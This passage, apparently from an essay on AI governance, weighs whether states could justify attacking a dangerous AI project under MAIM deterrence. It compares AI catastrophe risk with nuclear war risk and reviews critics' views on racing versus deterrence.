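Whether this justifies an attack depends on the probabilities. Suppose, cautiously, that an AI catastrophe and a nuclear war would be equally bad, that a project has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that an attack has a 50% chance of stopping it. The attack would reduce the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points, so it would be worthwhile only if it raised the risk of nuclear war by less than that. Someone who put the danger from the project at 1% would accept an increase of no more than half a point. If the attack only delayed the project, the acceptable risk would be lower still. People who agree about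 the value of human life can therefore disagree about an attack because they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

Supporters of MAIM also say that the real alternative to it is a race that could itself lead to war, not the peace its critics compare it with. Rendall and colleagues agree that a race would be dangerous, partly because it would raise tensions over Taiwan and its chip factories, but conclude that the United States should try to avoid the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find that both racing and deterrence increase the risk of escalation, though deterrence may at least allow more time for safety research.

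This defense is less convincing when the United States and China have already agreed to slow down and the holdout is a smaller country. That country might need years to catch up, which would give members time to offer it better terms or cut off its supplies. The MIRI Technical Governance Team admits that the threat of force could also fail because members who doubted they could stop a project in time might leave the agreement and join the race themselves.
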